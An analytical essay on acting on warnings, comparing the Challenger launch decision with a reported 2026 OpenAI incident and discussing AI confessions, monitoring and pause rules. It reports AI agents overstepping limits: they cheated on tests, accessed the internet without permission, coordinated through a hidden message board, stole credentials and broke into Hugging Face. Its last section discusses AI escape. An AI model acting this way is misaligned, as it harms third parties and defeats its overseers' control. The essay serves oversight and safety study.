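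Having AI read transcripts saves time, but it can miss incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, Anthropic used AI to search 141,000 test transcripts for security incidents, partly because there were so many. At ten minutes each, people would have needed 23,500 hours to read them. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth, which Anthropic identified later while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

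### Choosing a response

Someone also has to decide what to do about each confession. Companies divide authority differently, but a typical arrangement might look like this.

| Response | Who can order it | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the user | The product team | Users' attention and trust | The user may not know what to do |
| Discard the answer | The product team or the user | Another run and a delay | Cannot undo an action already taken |
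| Retrain the model | The head of model training | Computing time and weeks of work | Does not help current users |
| Stop the system | An executive responsible for the service | Everyone loses the service | Does not repair the cause |

By the cost–loss rule, acting on an unchecked confession is worthwhile if the response costs less than 31% of the loss it would avoid. One inexpensive response would be to discard all 2,880 answers automatically and run the tasks again, which would increase the company's computing by about 3% and require no reviewers. But if an impossible task caused the misconduct, the second run will probably go wrong too. The company would also remain unaware of anything an agent had already done outside the run.

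Telling every user would produce 1,980 false alarms a day, and people might soon ignore the notices. A useful notice would state the fault and the remedy, for example, "I couldn't pass the last test without breaking your specification, so please check which one is right." The company could reserve these notices for faults the user can check.

Retraining can make later confessions less reliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever it confesses, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by hiding its misconduct. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that monitoring tools may become less effective when developers use them to train away bad behaviour. OpenAI avoids this problem during confession training by using a separate reward, but the problem returns if someone later uses the confessions to decide which answers to punish.

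It is often safer to look for a shared cause and fix it. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence giving the specification priority over a conflicting test, none of the seven models they tested cheated in any of 280 attempts. A company whose agents kept confessing to the same kind of cheating could check for contradictory instructions before considering retraining.

Stopping the whole system would interrupt 99,000 clean runs a day, so it makes sense only for a severe or spreading danger. Suspending one agent disrupts much less work. If an agent reports that it has copied passwords to an outside server, a named engineer on duty should have the authority to suspend it immediately and block the passwords without an executive's approval.

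### What companies have done with confessions

No study or company document published in 2026 appears to describe what a developer did with the reports of a model trained to confess. The closest accounts concern misconduct that companies found in other ways. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after observing incidents, and turned the failures into new tests. It says that improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely in use.

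According to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI has also begun publishing incident reports under a new framework. These are the company's own disclosures and don't show whether anyone acts on its models' confessions. An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting this kind of misconduct.

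A company that uses confessions could publish how many it received in a month, how many it checked, and how many of those were true. It could also report what it did about the true ones, how long this took, and whether the same fault recurred. If it received 80,000 confessions and changed nothing, readers could ask whether the faults were trivial or nobody had been assigned to fix them.

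## Alarms inside organisations, from Challenger to OpenAI

An employee who checks an AI agent's confession may find a serious fault but have no authority to stop the agent. She has to tell a manager, who may tell another, and each decides what to pass on and how to describe it. The person who can stop the agent may hear a milder version of the warning, or nothing. Warnings were weakened or lost in this way at NASA in 1986, and something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2026.

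### The night before the launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals (O-rings), which had to close a gap as the booster ignited. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made them, had for years been discussing problems with these seals, especially problems caused by cold weather.

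The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) quotes witnesses at length about the evening before the launch. That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest previous launch, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). When the engineer Roger Boisjoly inspected the boosters from that flight, he found black soot between the first and second seals, which meant hot gas had got past the first. Cold rubber is stiffer, so he feared the first seal would close too slowly on the coming flight and the second might not hold.

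Thiokol presented its case at 8:45 pm in a teleconference with managers from the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joseph Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either. The warning was actionable because Thiokol had specified the danger, the action required and the temperature at which launching would be acceptable, and had told the responsible managers almost 13 hours before the planned launch.

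The managers at Marshall objected. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot behind the first seal. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more, but he could not put numbers on his concern when asked.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, began by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went up to the managers with photographs and a sketch of the joint, and stopped when they realised nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers made the decision without polling the engineers.

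At about 11 pm, Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had already said all he could to his own managers, but Thiokol had muted its line, so the NASA managers had not heard him and could easily take the silence for agreement.

### Having to prove that it would fail

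NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Lund testified that Thiokol had instead tried that evening to prove that the booster would not work, but could not. He realised only several days later that the roles had switched.

This reversal decided the outcome because nobody could show whether the seals would work or fail at 26°F. Under the usual rule, that uncertainty would have delayed the launch, but under the new rule the launch went ahead.

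The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have met the new standard even with perfect knowledge. The two boosters had six such joints, and five of them held. Any proof that the cold would make a joint fail would have been wrong about five of the six. Someone who demands proof of harm will reject most true warnings, since a warning claims only that harm may follow. By the cost–loss rule, even a small chance of losing the crew would have justified waiting for a warmer day.

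The managers had some evidence for their view. In two tests at 30°F, an O-ring had sealed before the joint would have begun to open, though the tests used a special rig instead of a real joint. Thiokol had also found that a ring could seal with a large piece cut out of it. Mason said the second finding, which had not come across clearly earlier in the evening, was important in changing the recommendation.

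The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. The discussion covered only the flights with damaged seals, which had occurred at both low and high temperatures. The Rogers Commission later included the flights without damage and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage only about once in 300 times. The Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the pattern look a little stronger than it is. Still, counting all 24 flights would have given Boisjoly the numbers he was asked for.

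### Who heard about it

Two more senior NASA managers, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, could have stopped the launch. Neither took part in the teleconference.

| Manager | Position | What he heard before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Mulloy | Booster manager at Marshall | The whole teleconference, except Thiokol's private discussion |
| Stanley Reinartz | Shuttle project manager at Marshall | The same |
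| William Lucas | Director of Marshall | At 7 pm, that some Thiokol staff were concerned. At 5 am, that the matter had been resolved |
| Arnold Aldrich | Manager of the whole shuttle programme | At 11:30 pm, that bad weather would delay the ships that recovered the boosters |
| Jesse Moore | Head of space flight at NASA headquarters | Nothing about Thiokol's objection |

Reinartz's deputy had suggested telling Aldrich as early as the first, shorter call at 5:45 pm. The deputy understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay. Reinartz thought the company was only raising questions, and he decided not to tell Aldrich.

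Mulloy called Aldrich after the second teleconference to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention that he had just spent more than two hours discussing whether the boosters were safe. He told the Commission that there was a written limit for weather in the recovery area but none for joint temperature, and that he considered the seals a matter for his own level of management, which had resolved it. One commissioner, General Donald Kutyna, said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

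Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. He had heard that everyone agreed. The statement that a concern had been raised and resolved was true in a narrow sense, since Thiokol had formally changed its recommendation, but it omitted that the engineers had not changed their minds.

The Commission concluded that those who decided to launch would very probably have waited had they known all the facts. The senior managers said they would have waited, but they said so after seven people had died, and hindsight may have made them overestimate how strongly they would have reacted. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, doubted that poor communication was the underlying problem. It blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol who had failed to fix the joint.

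If managers at Marshall had passed every technical dispute to Aldrich, he would have had no time for anything else. A narrower rule would have been enough here. If a contractor recommends against a launch and then reverses that recommendation the same night, the person who can stop the launch should hear the reasons for both recommendations, preferably from someone who still opposes launching.

### Gradual acceptance or pressure to launch

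In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She called her explanation the *normalisation of deviance*. The designers had not expected the O-rings to be damaged. When the first one was, engineers studied it and found reasons to consider the damage acceptable, and the shuttle flew safely. The next damaged ring then looked less alarming, and slightly worse damage could become acceptable in the same way, without anyone breaking a rule.

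The record supports much of this. After a nozzle joint was damaged in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Even Boisjoly's main chart on the night before the launch was one Thiokol had already used to explain why it was safe to keep flying. He thought that flying was acceptable within the range of past experience and that 26°F was far outside it.

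Other accounts emphasise the schedule more. The Rogers Commission devoted a chapter, "Pressures on the System", to the demands of NASA's ambitious flight programme, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy acknowledged he might have said that a 53°F limit could keep NASA from launching until April. Boisjoly felt his managers were under a lot of pressure, but Mason said such remarks had made little difference to him.

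NASA was sometimes willing to delay a launch, and had postponed the same flight earlier that day because of crosswinds. This fits Vaughan's account, since the wind broke a written limit and the cold did not. But her account explains less well why Marshall's managers argued so hard against a recommendation to wait. Lund said that he had never heard comments like theirs from Marshall before, so the evening was not a routine review. Vaughan's explanation is compatible with one based on schedule pressure. Years of accepting damage to the seals probably made them seem less dangerous, while the schedule gave managers a reason to demand more proof from the engineers.

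Schedule pressure and normalisation suggest different remedies, though. A manager worried about schedule pressure could give the decision to someone with no stake in the launch date. That person might still accept the damaged seals if every earlier review had accepted them. To guard against normalisation, NASA would have needed to compare each new case with the original design standard instead of with the previous flight.

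### Governments that had been warned

Governments can fail to act even when a warning reaches their leaders. George and Holl (1997) studied why early signs of a war or humanitarian crisis often produce no response in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. Better intelligence may not help, because leaders can have other reasons to wait. Early warnings are usually uncertain, and taking one seriously may force a leader to choose between unattractive options. Waiting for clearer evidence postpones that choice, but by the time the evidence is clear, the easiest options may be gone.

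In October 1990, American intelligence agencies predicted that Yugoslavia would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and probably break up within two. They were largely right, but their forecast gave leaders no promising action to take, because the agencies also thought the United States could do little to hold the country together.

In January 1994, by contrast, Roméo Dallaire, the UN peacekeeping commander in Rwanda, proposed a specific action. He cabled New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi civilians, and that he intended to seize the weapons. UN headquarters replied that this went beyond his mandate and told him to take the information to Rwanda's president. The genocide began in April and killed hundreds of thousands of people. Seizing the weapons might not have prevented it, and officials had reason to fear a raid because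 18 American soldiers had died in Somalia three months earlier. But they knew what Dallaire wanted to do and had the authority to allow it.

A government can respond to an uncertain warning with a cheap, reversible step, such as gathering more information, sending an envoy or preparing the decision it may have to make later, just as one might call out an engineer to look at a compressor before paying to move all the stock. George and Holl's argument does not mean that governments should intervene after every early warning, since many of the crises never come.

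### What OpenAI's staff knew and decided

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. A technical report that OpenAI published in August records several earlier alarms.

| Date in 2026 | What staff had found | What they did |
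|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of disallowed internet access | The report mentions no action |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test in which agents were using a shared software service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, then patched it and restricted access by 6 July |
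| 7 July | – | Resumed the tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Contacted the company as a customer, to check on OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | Another alert led to the same type of test | Began stopping the active tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had replaced after the break-in | Told Hugging Face of the connection and blocked the test entirely |

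The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming, and the break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents a week after it ended, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

Staff responded quickly on 5 July, but they mostly treated the problem as a software weakness, which they repaired and reported to the software's maker. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not then know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. Yet responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. As at NASA, people inside the organisation knew an important fact that those in charge of the response did not.

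The decision on 27 June is hard to judge. The agents were taking a test of hacking, so signs of hacking had an obvious innocent explanation. A fair reviewer would also leave out what investigators discovered later by searching old records, such as the agents' first message on 12 May, because staff did not know about it at the time. But the responders knew that agents were communicating through a service meant only for installing software. From that they could see that the test was no longer working as designed, even without predicting the attack on Hugging Face.

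Stopping would also have cost fairly little, since OpenAI interrupted the same kind of testing for a day or two in July anyway. As an invented example, suppose a pause costs $1 million, a break-in at another company costs $50 million, and investigating during the pause would prevent half of these break-ins. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 4%.

A pause would have achieved little if staff had only patched the software and restarted the test, as they did in July. They would also have had to ask why the agents were talking to each other. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing the tasks that seemed impossible would have taken away one of the agents' main reasons to look for a way round the rules.

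OpenAI doesn't identify who made the final decision on 27 June. It says on-call staff "advised" that the test could continue, so it's unclear whether anyone with the authority to stop it considered the question. An adviser may assume that a manager will decide, while the manager treats the advice as the decision.

### The employees' e-mails

Two employees apparently e-mailed top executives months before the attack with a broader concern, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report this in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times. They say they saw the messages and that executives ignored the warnings.

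The article relies partly on unnamed sources, and The New York Times has been suing OpenAI for copyright infringement since 2023. Both are reasons to look for confirmation, though neither makes the report false. According to an AI-generated summary above the article, executives put release deadlines first, and OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

E-mails written before the attack are better evidence than employees' later memories, because hindsight can't have changed them. They show what executives received, but not necessarily why the executives did nothing. To judge the executives, a reader would need to know whether the employees asked for a specific action, such as postponing a test until someone could monitor it, and whether they asked the person who could order it. If they complained only that monitoring was inadequate, each executive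 could more easily have left the problem to the others (diffusion of responsibility). The reader would also need to know how many similar warnings the same executives had received about problems that never happened.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI has since expanded the systems that monitor its models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If those paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

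The 19 July alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If these limits had applied and been met, staff would have received notice by 12:33 and paused the tests by 13:03, more than four and a half hours sooner. OpenAI's timeline shows agents getting into a store of 956 keys and other secrets at 14:43, which an earlier pause could have prevented. However, the alert came from a different security tool, so the new limits will help in such cases only if OpenAI applies them to all its alarms.

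OpenAI claims its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate already knowing what to look for, and a page does not guarantee that whoever answers will stop anything. Faster notice would have made less difference on 27 June, when the right kind of staff had already investigated and decided the test could continue.

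The second rule addresses that problem by putting the burden of proof back where NASA normally placed it. Staff should now pause unless they can show that the alert is false, whereas before they had to show that an agent would do harm. This is probably the most valuable change, but it depends on what counts as false. On 27 June, responders found that the activity was real and came from a hacking test. One person might call that a true alert, while another might call it false because the activity had an explanation. OpenAI could prevent this disagreement by defining an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or someone had authorised it in advance.

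The rule will also cause unnecessary pauses. Suppose staff receive 60 severe alerts a month, of which three are real, and can clear 45 of the 57 false ones within half an hour. They would have to pause work 15 times, 12 of them unnecessarily. If each pause lasted four hours, researchers would lose 48 hours of work a month on the affected projects to false alerts. This may be acceptable, but the researchers will want staff to clear alerts faster, and staff may start to do so without looking closely. OpenAI could check for this by having someone else review a sample of cleared alerts, and by counting how often staff let work continue past the limit.

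OpenAI also promises to clarify who can make decisions such as pausing work, isolating a system, notifying other companies and approving a restart. It has not yet published who will make them. An on-call employee should be able to pause a test alone, because a wrong pause is usually easy to reverse. The rule for restarting should be stricter, since OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July without its leaders understanding what the agents had been doing. A second person could be responsible for approving a restart, and could require a written explanation of why the agents had misbehaved and proof that staff had repaired the software.

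Some alerts will go unanswered because the person on call is asleep or away from the phone. OpenAI says it is building a system that automatically ends tests if nobody responds within a short time. This would be a safe default, but it would not help when someone responds and makes the wrong decision.

Naming who can stop the work is not enough. At NASA, everyone knew that Aldrich and Moore could stop a launch, but their subordinates decided not to tell them about Thiokol's objection. OpenAI says it is also developing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past security boundaries and unauthorised communication between agents. If such a list had been in force on 27 June, it would have covered the message board, and staff would not have had to judge whether the board was important enough to report.

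### Would catching an AI make its developer stop?

In August 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published an essay called *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He doubted that it would, though many people concerned about AI assumed otherwise. He imagined a developer whose AI systems did most of its research, and which caught one of them secretly trying to run copies of itself without monitoring. He argued that staff could dismiss a single incident as odd behaviour, and that the developer would be reluctant to give up such valuable systems while its competitors kept going.

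The events of May to early July 2026 fit his forecast fairly well. OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and later found that agents had taken over an internal service. They patched the service and were running the tests again by 7 July. Nobody outside the company knew then except the software maker, which OpenAI had told about the weakness in its product.

OpenAI reacted much more strongly after the attack on Hugging Face. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that after its models had broken into other organisations during tests, it paused some of its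 higher-risk training for several weeks.

These pauses count against a strong version of the forecast, in which developers carry on regardless. But they were short, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model it shut down. It began releasing another powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, about six weeks after connecting the attack to its agents. The victim had also already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have handled it quietly.

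The company's decisions in September are stronger evidence against Shlegeris. On 20 September, an agent got round a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This did far less damage than the July attack, but OpenAI stopped the training run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), it also said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Later that month, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model failed to stay reliably within its permissions in internal tests. Giving up a planned release is expensive, and the company did so in response to a problem it had found itself.

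Shlegeris's scenario still differed in two ways. The agents in July broke out because they were trying to cheat on a test, and there is no good evidence they wanted to escape human control for its own sake. He was also mainly concerned with AI that a company uses internally for research, and a company can shelve a public release while its own researchers keep using the model. The broad pause in September did cover internal use, but it came when journalists and politicians were watching OpenAI closely. OpenAI says it will resume training only once it is confident it has additional safeguards. The length of the pause, and whether outsiders can check those safeguards, will be better evidence of OpenAI's willingness to stop than the announcement of the pause.
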